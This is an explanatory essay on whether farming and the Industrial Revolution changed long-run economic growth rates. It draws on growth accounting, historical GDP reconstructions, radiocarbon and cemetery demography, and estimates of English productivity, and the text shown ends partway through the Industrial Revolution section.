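# Historical discontinuities in economic growth: did farming, industry, electricity, aviation, computers and the internet change the long-run growth rate?

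## How long-run growth is measured and what counts as a change in its rate

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. For most of human history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Over the last two centuries, output per person in the richest countries has grown by a little under 2 percent a year, which doubles it in about 40 years. The adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution came between the early period of slow growth and this modern rate, and electricity, aviation, computers and the internet came afterward. All six raised what people could produce. It is harder to tell whether they also made output grow faster from then on or raised it once and left the growth rate unchanged, because the two outcomes look alike for the first decade or so.

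### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by producing goods and services in a country in a year. *Global GDP over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2025) uses this definition for its world series. Statisticians subtract what a baker pays for flour from what the baker earns for bread, to avoid counting the flour twice. Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a haircut, for example, costs much less there than in a rich country. Purchasing power parities, which are conversion rates based on the cost of a common basket of goods, remove most of this distortion. Gross world product (GWP) is the combined output of all economies, corrected for these price differences and for inflation.

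GDP divided by population gives output per person. It can rise simply because more people take jobs or work longer hours, which is part of the reason why, as the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden note, Americans still produce more per head than western Europeans. Labour productivity, output per hour worked, avoids that problem but has one of its own, since it goes up whenever firms install more of the machines they already know how to make. Economists who want to isolate technology and efficiency therefore turn to total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, uses the standard form:

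Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K the services of capital, L the services of labour (in the simplest version, hours worked) and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about 0.3. Rewriting the equation in growth rates gives the formula for growth accounting:

growth of Y ≈ α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L + growth of A

Each input's contribution to output growth is its income share times its own growth rate, and TFP growth is the remainder. Income shares are the weights because, in competitive markets, an extra hour of work or an extra machine earns roughly what it adds to output. *Backward Growth Accounting* (2025) gives the example of an economy whose output grows by 5 percent. Labour contributes 0.67 percentage points and capital 1.98, which leaves 2.35 points, or 47 percent of growth, to TFP.

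Nobody observes TFP directly. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes it as a technology multiplier that economists calculate as a residual, so it includes every error in the other terms and depends on how those terms are defined. One widely used American series counts gains in workers' education as part of the labour input, and Philippon finds a late slowdown in that version of TFP that is absent when he puts education back into the residual. Growth accounting also does not identify causes. When better technology makes investment more profitable, firms add capital, and the formula attributes the resulting growth to capital. With α at 0.3, steady TFP growth of 1 percent a year therefore eventually supports labour productivity growth of about 1.4 percent.

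The formula limits how much a narrow invention can add to national growth. An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and raises its productivity by 10 percent in a year adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth. Economists call the exceptions, such as steam and electricity, general-purpose technologies. Most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them.

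### Level effects and growth effects

An economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes 7.2 times as large in a century, while one that grows by 3 percent becomes 19.2 times as large. A technology that permanently changes the growth rate, for example from 2 to 3 percent, has a growth effect.

Suppose instead that a new technology adds a total of 10 percent to output over the ten years in which firms adopt it, with no further gains after that. Growth rises to about 3 percent during that decade and then returns to 2 percent. Output stays 10 percent higher than it would have been for as long as people keep using the technology. This is a level effect. After a century, it leaves the economy 8.0 times as large as at the start, compared with 19.2 times under the growth effect.

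At the end of the first decade, though, an economy that began at 100 stands at 134.1 with the level effect and 134.4 with the growth effect, a difference too small for any national accounts to detect. Ten years later the figures are 163 and 181, a gap that good modern data would show but most data from before 1850 would not. Because both hypotheses predict a burst of fast growth during adoption, it is close to hopeless to tell which effect a technology has while firms are still adopting it.

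In all the modern cases, steady growth of 2 percent may itself consist of level effects, with one invention after another raising output by, say, 10 percent and then adding nothing more. If so, a major technology could leave the growth rate unchanged and still have been indispensable, because growth would have slowed without it. We cannot observe what growth would have been without the technology. An unchanged rate is good evidence against a growth effect in the sense used here, but it does not show that the technology was unimportant.

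A structural break is a date at which a statistical test finds that the trend of a series changed. The test can show, for example, that the trend after 1830 differs from the one before by more than the usual noise. It cannot identify the cause, and wars, slumps and recoveries also change trends for a decade or two.

### Three shapes of growth

Writers on this subject use the word "linear" in two senses. Some mean that output rises by the same amount each year, which gives a straight line on an ordinary scale. Others mean that output grows by the same percentage each year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. Growth at a constant percentage rate eventually produces far more output than growth by a constant amount. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) argues that rich countries have grown linearly in the first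 sense since the Second World War.

The terms additive, exponential and superexponential avoid the confusion, and a single equation covers all of them. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes it from a 1960 article on world population:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B determines how the growth rate changes with size. If B is −1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to size, so output rises by a fixed amount each year and growth is additive. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy grows. Growth is then superexponential, and specifically hyperbolic, which means output would reach infinity at a finite date. The table starts each economy at 100 with a growth rate of 2 percent and sets B at 0.5 for the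 last case.

| Year | Additive: output (growth rate) | Exponential: output (growth rate) | Superexponential: output (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2.0%) |
| 25 | 150 (1.3%) | 164 (2.0%) | 178 (2.7%) |
| 50 | 200 (1.0%) | 269 (2.0%) | 400 (4.0%) |
| 75 | 250 (0.8%) | 442 (2.0%) | 1,600 (8.0%) |
| 100 | 300 (0.7%) | 724 (2.0%) | infinite |

No real economy reaches infinity, so the last column can describe only a limited stretch of history. Over the first 25 years, the three economies are still fairly close together, and a curve of any of these shapes would pass near most of the points in a noisy series. Philippon found that an additive and an exponential curve fit American TFP from 1947 to 1983 equally well. He could distinguish them only by using each to forecast the following decades.

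He concluded that TFP had risen each year by about 2.45 percent of its 1947 value. If so, TFP doubles from that value in about 40 years, and its percentage growth rate halves over the same period even though the annual increase stays the same. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion for the United States using Bayesian methods. Even when TFP growth is additive, output per hour rises by a larger amount each year because capital also accumulates, but its percentage growth rate still falls gradually towards zero.

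What counts as a change in growth therefore depends on the pattern one expects. A fall in the growth rate from 2 percent to 1 percent is a slowdown if one expects exponential growth, but normal if one expects additive growth. If one expects acceleration, even a constant 2 percent falls short. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the twentieth century in this way, as lagging behind the older accelerating trend. Below, "growth rate" means the percentage rate.

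### The Malthusian mechanism

Nobody recorded income per person in the distant past, so measuring growth then depends on an argument that goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. Suppose farmers find a better way to grow grain. Food per person rises, more children survive, and the population grows. But the amount of land stays the same, so each additional family works poorer soil or a smaller plot, and food per person falls again. Population stops growing when income has returned to the level at which births just replace deaths, so the better technique eventually leads to a larger population but no higher income per person.

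If income per person always returns to the same level, total output grows in the long run at the same rate as population. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, therefore treats population as a fair summary of the technology, capital and territory that people had for most of history.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect but reasonably strong. The economist Bradford De Long argues in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014) that a preindustrial population with plenty of food grows about 2.5 percent a year, roughly doubling every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. From 5000 BC to 1345 the world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year, and scarcity is the obvious candidate for what held it down. Skeletons are also evidence of scarcity, since adult men in preindustrial societies averaged about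 63 inches in height, compared with 69 both before agriculture and today.

Population is an imperfect proxy for output, because output per person also changed. Hanson (2000) uses it only until about 1500, when world output per person began to rise. Bolt and van Zanden report that output per person tripled around the North Sea between 1347 and 1820, while China's fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. Population can therefore be badly misleading for a single country over a century or two, but the error is tolerable for the whole world over millennia. By Bolt and van Zanden's figures, average world output per person in 1820 was 1,174 dollars at 2011 prices, about 1.7 times the World Bank's extreme poverty line of 694 dollars. Even if income had started at that line, its rise would be small compared with the growth in population, which on the usual estimates increased 180-fold,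 from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 720 million in 1750.

For the period before about 1800, therefore, the relevant measure is growth in total output. A single improvement in farming raises the population to a new ceiling, where it stops growing. This is a level effect. In a growth effect, the population keeps growing at a higher rate for centuries, which requires improvements to keep coming at a higher rate too.

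### Where the long series come from

Statistical offices have measured GDP worldwide only since the 1950s. Historians reconstructed nearly all earlier GDP figures from tax records, censuses, wages, prices and trade data. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* points out that nobody attempted a systematic estimate of national income before the seventeenth century. Two reconstructions dominate research on the very long run.

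The British economist Angus Maddison brought together estimates of world GDP for the past 2,000 years in *The World Economy*, and a group at the University of Groningen keeps them up to date. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022. Maddison compared countries' income levels once, at 1990 prices, and then used each country's estimated growth rates to work backwards. Errors accumulate along the way, and using newer prices does not remove them. When Bolt and van Zanden worked backwards from the better price survey of 2011, Iraq came out as the richest country in the world in 1820. They also checked both versions against independent comparisons of countries' incomes before 1940. The estimates based on 1990 prices accounted for 65 percent of the variation in those comparisons, and those based on 2011 prices for 57 percent, so the database still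 uses 1990 prices.

Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, made two corrections. They used the 2011 survey for the years after 1990 and added a direct comparison of American and British incomes around 1909. The second correction shows how uncertain even well-studied figures are, because it moved the date at which the United States overtook Britain from the early twentieth century to about 1880.

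The OECD chapter by the same two historians grades the data from 1, for the work of official agencies, to 4, for estimates from proxies. Every region gets a 1 for 1950, though the African figures remain comparatively weak. For 1820 no region does better than 3, and five of the eight get a 4. Coverage falls quickly before 1820. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) mentions income estimates from the centuries before the Industrial Revolution for 13 countries. Even the best of these are not very reliable for individual years. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* discusses Holland, where the figures support little more than the conclusion that 1546 was a rather bad year and 1547 a much better one.

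For most of the world between 1500 and 1820, Maddison assumed growth rates rather than estimating them. He used zero for Asia and Africa, 0.1 percent a year for Latin America and eastern Europe, and 0.2 percent for western Europe. If a statistical test on his data shows slow, smooth growth in those centuries, the result reflects these assumptions. Later work has revised the European figures. Emanuele Felice, in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, puts European income in 1500 above 1,000 dollars, compared with Maddison's 771. The higher starting point implies slower growth from 1500 to 1800, and so a sharper contrast with the growth that followed.

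The second reconstruction, De Long's (1998) *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, reaches much further back. De Long began with estimates of world population for the past million years. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per person. He assumed that the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. In the later reprint, he wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". Because the series derives incomes before 1820 from population figures, using them as evidence that income and population rose together would be circular.

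The income assumption has a fairly small effect on estimates of total output. De Long also calculated a version in which income stays flat until 1500, and the two versions differ by about a fifth for that year. The estimates depend almost entirely on the population figures, which are based on little evidence. Hanson observes that all the figures before 10,000 BC come from one 1960 article, and he replaced them with later estimates based largely on genetic evidence. For the period since 10,000 BC, De Long's figures come largely from a population atlas that McEvedy and Jones published in 1978. Maddison used the same atlas for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Because the two series share this source, their agreement about the ancient world is only weak confirmation of either.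 The chart in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* is not independent evidence either, since it joins World Bank figures from 1990 onwards to Maddison growth rates for everything earlier.

De Long's preferred series for world output includes an adjustment for new goods that enlarges the acceleration after 1800 by assumption. Ordinary GDP comparisons value past output at recent prices and leave out the benefit of gaining goods that earlier people could not buy at any price. De Long judged that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in output per person since then by four. There is a good case that new goods made people better off than GDP shows, but the factor of four is a guess. World output grows by 2.7 percent a year from 1800 to 1990 with the adjustment and by 2.0 percent without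 it, while growth before 1800 is the same in both versions. Anyone who fits a curve to De Long's numbers therefore has to say which version they used.

### The frontier and the world

A frontier economy has the highest productivity of its time. It cannot grow by copying richer countries, so its growth is the best available measure of how fast new technology raises output. Bolt and van Zanden place the Netherlands at the frontier in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Britain from about 1780 and the United States from the 1870s. Countries behind the frontier can grow much faster for a time by adopting methods already developed elsewhere, as Japan did until it caught up in the 1980s.

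World growth combines frontier growth with catch-up growth, so it can move in the opposite direction from frontier growth. Between 2000 and 2010, average growth in countries' output per person, weighted by population, was 4.2 percent a year, the fastest decade in Bolt and van Zanden's record since 1820. China's output per person doubled in those ten years, while that of the United States grew by 0.7 percent a year. If countries are weighted by the size of their economies instead, the fastest decade is the 1960s, at 3.1 percent a year. A claim that "growth is accelerating" can therefore be true on one of these measures and false on the others.

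Population growth also has to be kept separate from growth in output per person. American output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, but Roodman notes that population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, so growth in total output has slowed considerably. The per-person rate is itself uncertain. Roodman puts it at 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and Boppart and Klenow (2026), in *Growth*, put it at about 1.5 percent over 200 years. Over two centuries, output per person would grow 29-fold at the first rate and about 20-fold at the second.

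For farming, the only usable measure is total output, with population as a proxy. From the Industrial Revolution onwards, the relevant measure is output per person or per hour worked in the leading economy, first Britain and then the United States.

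## The shift from foraging to farming

Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and for most of that time they lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. About 12,000 years ago the last ice age ended and the Holocene, the warm period that continues today, began. Over the following millennia people in several parts of the world began to plant crops and herd animals.

Farmland feeds more people per square mile than wild land does, but that alone implies only a level effect. For a growth effect, the number of people the land could feed would have to keep rising, and faster than it had among foragers. There are no population counts from prehistory, so archaeologists have to use evidence such as charcoal and bones to distinguish the two effects.

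### Estimating population from radiocarbon and graves

Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die. A laboratory can estimate the age of a piece of charcoal or bone from the amount that remains. The estimate has a margin of error, so each object has a spread of probable dates. Archaeologists add up the spreads for thousands of objects from one region. A larger population lights more fires and leaves more rubbish, so the height of the summed curve indicates how large the population was relative to other periods. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the curve is the population's growth rate.

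Older material is more likely to have rotted or washed away, which exaggerates growth unless researchers correct for it. Converting laboratory measurements into calendar years creates some false spikes, and excavators tend to take too many samples from conspicuous ceremonial sites. The method also gives a forager camp the same weight as a farming village that may have held several times as many people.

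Cemeteries provide evidence about birth rates. The usual measure, the juvenility index, is the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 divided by the number aged 5 and over. It leaves out younger children because their skeletons are often missing. A high index mainly reflects a high birth rate rather than a high death rate among the young, because a population with many births has many young people, and so many of its dead are young.

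Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, compared nearly 20,000 skeletons from 138 cemeteries using an index that was 0.223 for nomadic foragers and 0.254 for settled farmers. From a similar sample, he estimated that births rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people a year over the first thousand years of the change. In *When the world's population took off*, he later put the increase at about two births per woman. He attributes it to mothers' energy balance, since a woman who no longer walks long distances carrying a child, and who eats more cereals, recovers her fertility sooner after giving birth. Births rose similarly among the Nunamiut of northern Alaska, within one generation, when they settled between 1950 and 1965.

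Archaeologists call this rise in births and the rise in deaths that followed the Neolithic demographic transition, after the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. The index does not directly measure deaths. If births had stayed at 53 per 1,000 and deaths at 40, the population would have grown by 1.3 percent a year and multiplied more than 300,000-fold in a millennium. Deaths must therefore have risen almost as much as births, and the growth rate depends on a small gap between the two that archaeologists cannot measure from cemeteries.

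### The finding that farmers grew no faster than foragers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, measured population growth from radiocarbon dates. They summed 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging throughout the period studied. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the summed total rose by an average of 0.041 ± 0.003 percent a year. This rate agreed, within the margin of error, with a published rate for Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming, and with rates for Australia and for North America as a whole.

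The three researchers concluded that farming did not speed up long-run growth. They thought a cause common to the whole species, such as the global climate or human biology, held the rate at about 0.04 percent almost everywhere. Kelly went further in an interview with Wyoming Public Media (2016), suggesting that the only big change in demographic history came in the nineteenth century. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, welcomed the result as showing what careful radiocarbon work can achieve.

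The growth rate is so low that tiny changes in family size would have altered it. Using the survival rates of modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that women needed an average of 4.11 births to sustain growth of 0.04 percent, and that 4.15 births would have doubled it. Two extra births per woman would have raised growth enormously unless deaths also rose.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. Zahid and colleagues also cite a world growth rate of 0.043 percent, but it comes from population estimates with a stated error of 100 percent. They fitted their rate for Wyoming and Colorado only to the millennia when the curve was rising. The curve levelled off and then fell between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people moved away, though the curve for the whole continent has no such dip.

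### The surge after farming arrived

Farming reached central Europe about 7,500 years ago and Britain, Ireland and southern Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago. If each arrival set off a local burst of growth, averaging the regions by calendar date would blur the bursts together. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) therefore measures time in each of 24 regions from the date when farming arrived there.

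The surge is easy to see on this timescale. In 101 cemeteries, the median juvenility index was 0.164 before farming and 0.268 after it. The index rose for about 720 years and then stayed roughly level for nearly a thousand. In the radiocarbon curve, based on 8,023 dates, population grew by 0.172 percent a year for 420 years, which doubled it, and then shrank by 0.024 percent a year for 840 years. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so their strong correlation (0.86) is reassuring, although the cemetery sample is too small to confirm the later decline.

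These results look like a refutation of Zahid and colleagues, but the arithmetic reconciles them. Over the whole cycle of 1,260 years, the boom and the decline average out to growth of 0.041 percent a year, the same as among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado. So close a match is partly luck. Still, a long-run average of 0.04 percent is what one would expect to find in Europe even if farming had set off a large surge. (Zahid and colleagues took their European rate from an earlier paper by several members of Downey's team.)

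Other regions had similar booms. In the central Mediterranean, 5,263 dates indicate that the population began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined over a long period (*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*). In Kyushu, in southern Japan, population growth changed markedly about a century after rice farming began, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. Some of this growth came from migration. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) models incoming farmers who compete with resident foragers and absorb some of them. In the model, when the farmer population grows fast and the forager population grows slowly, farmers fill the land in 300 to 400 years.

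Researchers disagree more about the decline than about the surge. *Tracing long-term demographic changes*, a set of population estimates for Europe, shows no steep fall after the first boom in central Europe and southern Scandinavia. Instead, it shows a second major increase around 3000 BC, which it links to ploughing techniques, the wheel and the wagon. There is good evidence of a separate, later decline. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports pollen from 2900 to 2500 BC that indicates forest growing back over abandoned fields.

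A burst of population growth that lasts a few centuries and ends at a higher population is a level effect. Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement held between two and eight times as many people as a forager one. Farming reached different places at very different times, taking about 4,000 years to cross Europe. With the bursts spread out like this, world population would grow for millennia even if no single region's did.

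### What radiocarbon can measure

In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) object that the radiocarbon curve is too coarse to show how fast populations grew. Forager populations that anthropologists have studied directly often grow by 1 to 2 percent a year. Tallavaara and Jørgensen also used tax records from the 1550s onwards to follow the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, whose communities grew by 1 to 3 percent a year for a few decades at a time and then crashed, sometimes after war and sometimes when game ran short.

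Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would show such swings by simulating a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic laboratory errors and built the summed curve in the usual way. The swings disappeared, and the curve showed only the average population, which changed when the simulated environment became richer or poorer.

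The table sets some of the forager rates they collected beside Downey and colleagues' rate for the first European farmers.

| Population | Length of period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ache foragers, Paraguay | 40 years | 2% |
| First farmers, central and north-western Europe | 420 years | 0.17% |
| Foragers, Kuril Islands | 500 years | 0.2% |
| Foragers, Australia | 5,000 years | 0.04% |
| Foragers, Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.04% |

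The measured growth rate falls as the period gets longer, because longer periods include more of the crashes. The farmers' 0.17 percent and the foragers' 0.04 percent were measured over different lengths of time, so they don't show that farmers grew four times as fast. Over a comparable 500 years, foragers in the Kuril Islands grew slightly faster than the farmers. The case for a farming surge is that growth sped up after farming arrived in region after region, and that much larger settlements resulted.

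The objection is a serious problem for any attempt to infer births per woman from the 0.04 percent growth rate, as Zahid and colleagues did. It is less of a problem for their comparison of long-run rates, because Tallavaara and Jørgensen accept that the radiocarbon curve follows the ceiling on population. They disagree with Zahid and colleagues about what could raise that ceiling. They argue that foragers depend on what nature provides, so their numbers can grow over the long run only if the environment becomes more productive.

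### Growth before the Holocene

Whatever held population growth at 0.04 percent a year cannot have done so for the whole of human history. At that rate, a population doubles in about 1,730 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.0004) and becomes about 10^17 times as large in 100,000 years. A band of 100 people would have had about 10^19 descendants, more than a billion for every person alive today.

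Zahid and colleagues ran the same calculation backwards from one billion people in 1800. At 0.04 percent growth, the population would have been a few individuals about 50,000 years ago. They consider this roughly consistent with the small African population that genetic studies suggest, though they acknowledge that the true number was larger. But they also say that people had already spread into Europe, Asia and Australia by then, which a few individuals could not have done.

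Average population growth must have been far lower before the Holocene. The world's population in 10,000 BC is usually estimated at 4 million. Even if all of those people descended from a single couple living 100,000 years ago, growth averaged only 0.016 percent a year over those 88,000 years. If the starting population was 10,000, which is more realistic, the average was 0.007 percent. From 10,000 BC to 1750, the average was 0.044 percent. This several-fold increase is why Hanson can treat farming as a growth mode of its own, whether or not farming caused the increase.

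Forager populations can grow quickly. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) examined ten small-scale societies and found average growth of 1.6 percent a year. At only 1 percent, 100 people would become 7.5 billion in under 2,000 years. They think the most likely explanation for near-zero growth in the distant past is a combination of occasional catastrophes with somewhat lower fertility or higher mortality than modern foragers have. A permanent acceleration therefore required something that kept raising the number of people who could survive, rather than a greater capacity to reproduce.

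The date of the acceleration is uncertain. De Long's population figures imply growth of 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BC to 1345. Combined with the 180-fold increase since 10,000 BC, that leaves at most about 0.015 percent a year for the first five millennia of the Holocene, which places most of the acceleration in the period when farming was spreading. But the radiocarbon record from Wyoming and Colorado shows growth of 0.04 percent a year much earlier, among people who did not farm. This record covers only a small part of the world, but it deserves more weight there because, as Tallavaara and Jørgensen point out, the prehistoric part of world population series is usually assumption rather than data.

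### Climate as a rival cause

The Holocene brought warmer weather, more carbon dioxide in the air and a relatively stable climate. These changes would have helped wild plants as well as crops, so the end of the ice age could have increased the number of foragers and made farming possible at the same time.

A model by Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, makes clear what each explanation requires:

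change in population = r × p − S × p² / K

Here p is population, r its maximum growth rate, S how strongly living together in larger groups slows growth, and K the productivity of the food supply. Growth stops when p reaches r × K / S. If K doubles once, population eventually doubles and then stops growing, which is the level effect again. For population to keep growing by 0.04 percent a year, K has to rise by 0.04 percent a year (or S has to fall). A better climate and better techniques both raise K, so in this model they are substitutes, and we cannot tell from a population curve which one caused the growth.

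Eastern North America is a strong case for population growth driven by something other than farming. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes how Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to trace population there. It nearly doubled around 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, but the region's first domesticated plants appeared only about 5,000 years ago. Population growth may therefore have driven people in that region to farm. Zahid and colleagues also cite genetic studies in which the main expansions of the human population began before the Neolithic.

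Studies disagree about whether climate drove Europe's population booms and busts. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links them to solar activity and periods of stable climate. Downey and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the same group, report very little correlation between regional booms and the climate record. The timing favours farming as the cause of the first surge. Population took off in central Europe when farmers arrived there, and in Britain when farmers arrived there more than a thousand years later. A warm period that had begun thousands of years earlier does not explain this timing.

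Evidence from the Americas strengthens the point. Farming began there 7,000 to 8,000 years later than in the Old World, yet Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji found a comparable rise in the share of young skeletons in American cemeteries, as Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006) reports. A change in global climate would have affected both hemispheres at about the same time.

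Climate is a better explanation for growth among foragers early in the Holocene, though it would have to account for a large increase, since 0.041 percent a year over 7,000 years is nearly 18-fold growth. Settlers spreading into empty land could account for that much growth, but at 1 percent a year they would have reached it in about 300 years. Better hunting and gathering techniques probably contributed too, although radiocarbon data cannot confirm this.

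People also switched to farming gradually. Freeman and colleagues note that in many regions they were slow to specialise in domesticated plants. Tending a few crops alongside wild food takes little effort, whereas intensive farming takes a lot of work before it becomes worthwhile. In their model, people start with the easier step and take the next one only after population growth has made food scarce. The pauses could be long. The farming frontier stopped south of Denmark for more than a millennium after about 5200 BC, then moved quickly as far as central Sweden after 4000 BC. A change that took thousands of years, and started at different times on different continents, would produce a gradual bend in world population rather than a sharp break.

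The arrival of farming alone cannot account for all the growth that followed, either. At 0.04 percent a year, population multiplies 55-fold in 10,000 years, far more than the two- to eightfold difference between forager and farming settlements. Later improvements such as the plough, together with the spread of farming to new land, had to supply much of the rest. If farming changed the long-run growth rate, it did so by making possible a long series of improvements, each of which had a level effect.

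### Living standards among early farmers

This growth does not imply that people became better off. In work that Zahid and colleagues cite, the economist Samuel Bowles concluded in 2011 that the first farmers got no more food per hour of growing cereals than foragers got per hour of foraging. Farming's advantage was that it produced more food per acre, and under the Malthusian mechanism the extra food led to a larger population.

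If Bocquet-Appel's birth rates are right, life expectancy at birth was roughly six years lower among early farmers than among foragers. When a population is neither growing nor shrinking, life expectancy at birth equals one divided by the birth rate, and growth was close enough to zero for this rule to apply. The foragers' rate of 40 births per 1,000 people implies a life expectancy of about 25 years, and the farmers' rate of 53 implies about 19. Most of the difference probably came from deaths in early childhood, which the cemetery index leaves out.

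De Long reported that men in preindustrial societies were short, which is consistent with a decline. But his comparison covers farming societies over thousands of years, and mothers who recovered their fertility sooner must have had energy to spare, at least at first. The earliest farmers may have eaten reasonably well for some generations, until their population reached the limit of what the land could feed.

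## The Industrial Revolution in England

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from the 1760s to the 1830s. In those decades British inventors built machines for spinning cotton, James Watt improved the steam engine, and factories began to replace workshops. Economists long assumed that sustained growth also began then. England is a good place to test this assumption because its records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century.

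In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used these records to estimate English TFP from 1250 to 1870. They found no growth before 1600, growth of about 2 percent a decade (0.2 percent a year) from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade (0.5 percent a year) from 1810 to 1860. Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2 percent a decade and about 140 years at 5 percent.

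### Why wages alone mislead

Workers' pay is an obvious measure of early growth, but it can also rise because the population falls. The real wages of English building labourers rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. The Black Death of 1348 killed about a third of the population, further plagues followed, and by 1450 England had half as many people as in 1300. The survivors had more land each, so they produced more per head using the same methods as before.

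Wages fell again as the population recovered after 1450. By 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If production methods had improved since then, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more.

After 1600, wages understate productivity growth rather than overstate it. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, but the population was growing fast, from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and productivity had to rise just to keep wages from collapsing. Economic historians call this period of flat pay Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of taking the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think population growth explains the pause.

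### Separating productivity from population

Their simplest model is the production function used in growth accounting, with a fixed amount of land in place of capital. It gives the wage as:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is TFP, Z is land and L is labour. For a given A, this equation is the labour demand curve, along which the wage falls as the number of workers rises. Taking logarithms gives:

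log W = constant + log A − α × log L

A plague moves the economy along the curve, because L falls and W rises while A stays the same. Better methods raise A and shift the whole curve, so the same number of workers earn more. Anyone who knows W, L and α can therefore calculate A.

The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because it changed the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the workforce raises wages by 62 percent even if production methods don't improve.

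They then allowed the average growth rate of A to change twice. They fixed one change at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution and estimated the date of the other, which could fall between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, both in this simple model and in the more elaborate ones. The exact date is uncertain, since the simple model gives a probability of 59 percent that the change came before 1640 and 73 percent that it came before 1680. The acceleration may also have been gradual, because growth in the simple model was 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from then until 1810. A model with only one break before 1810 would show a gradual acceleration as a single step.

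The method depends on wages reflecting what workers produced. If employers had always underpaid workers by the same proportion, the results would not change. But if competition for workers slowly increased, the resulting rise in pay would wrongly appear as productivity growth. The results also depend on working time. One reconstruction suggests that the English worked many more days a year after 1600 than in the fifteenth century. Using those figures raises the two growth rates to 3 and 6 percent a decade but does not change the estimated date when growth began.

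An older series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find it was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their figure is easier to believe, because a separate estimate for farming alone shows a rise of 162 percent, and Clark himself said that only measurement error could explain the swings in his series.

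Finding no productivity growth in England before 1600 is consistent with the slow growth of world population since the end of the ice age. When a Malthusian economy grows steadily, productivity grows at α times the rate of population, so population growth of 0.04 percent a year requires productivity growth of only about 0.03 percent. The margin of error for England before 1600 runs from about −0.1 to 0.1 percent a year, which is too wide to distinguish such slow growth from none.

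### The falling importance of land

In the simple model, productivity growth jumps in 1810 from 4 percent a decade to 19 percent, or a little under 2 percent a year. Adding capital to the model lowers the two rates to 3 and 16 percent, because some of the rise in wages came from more equipment. The rates fall to 2 and 5 percent only when Bouscasse and colleagues also let the importance of land change after 1760.

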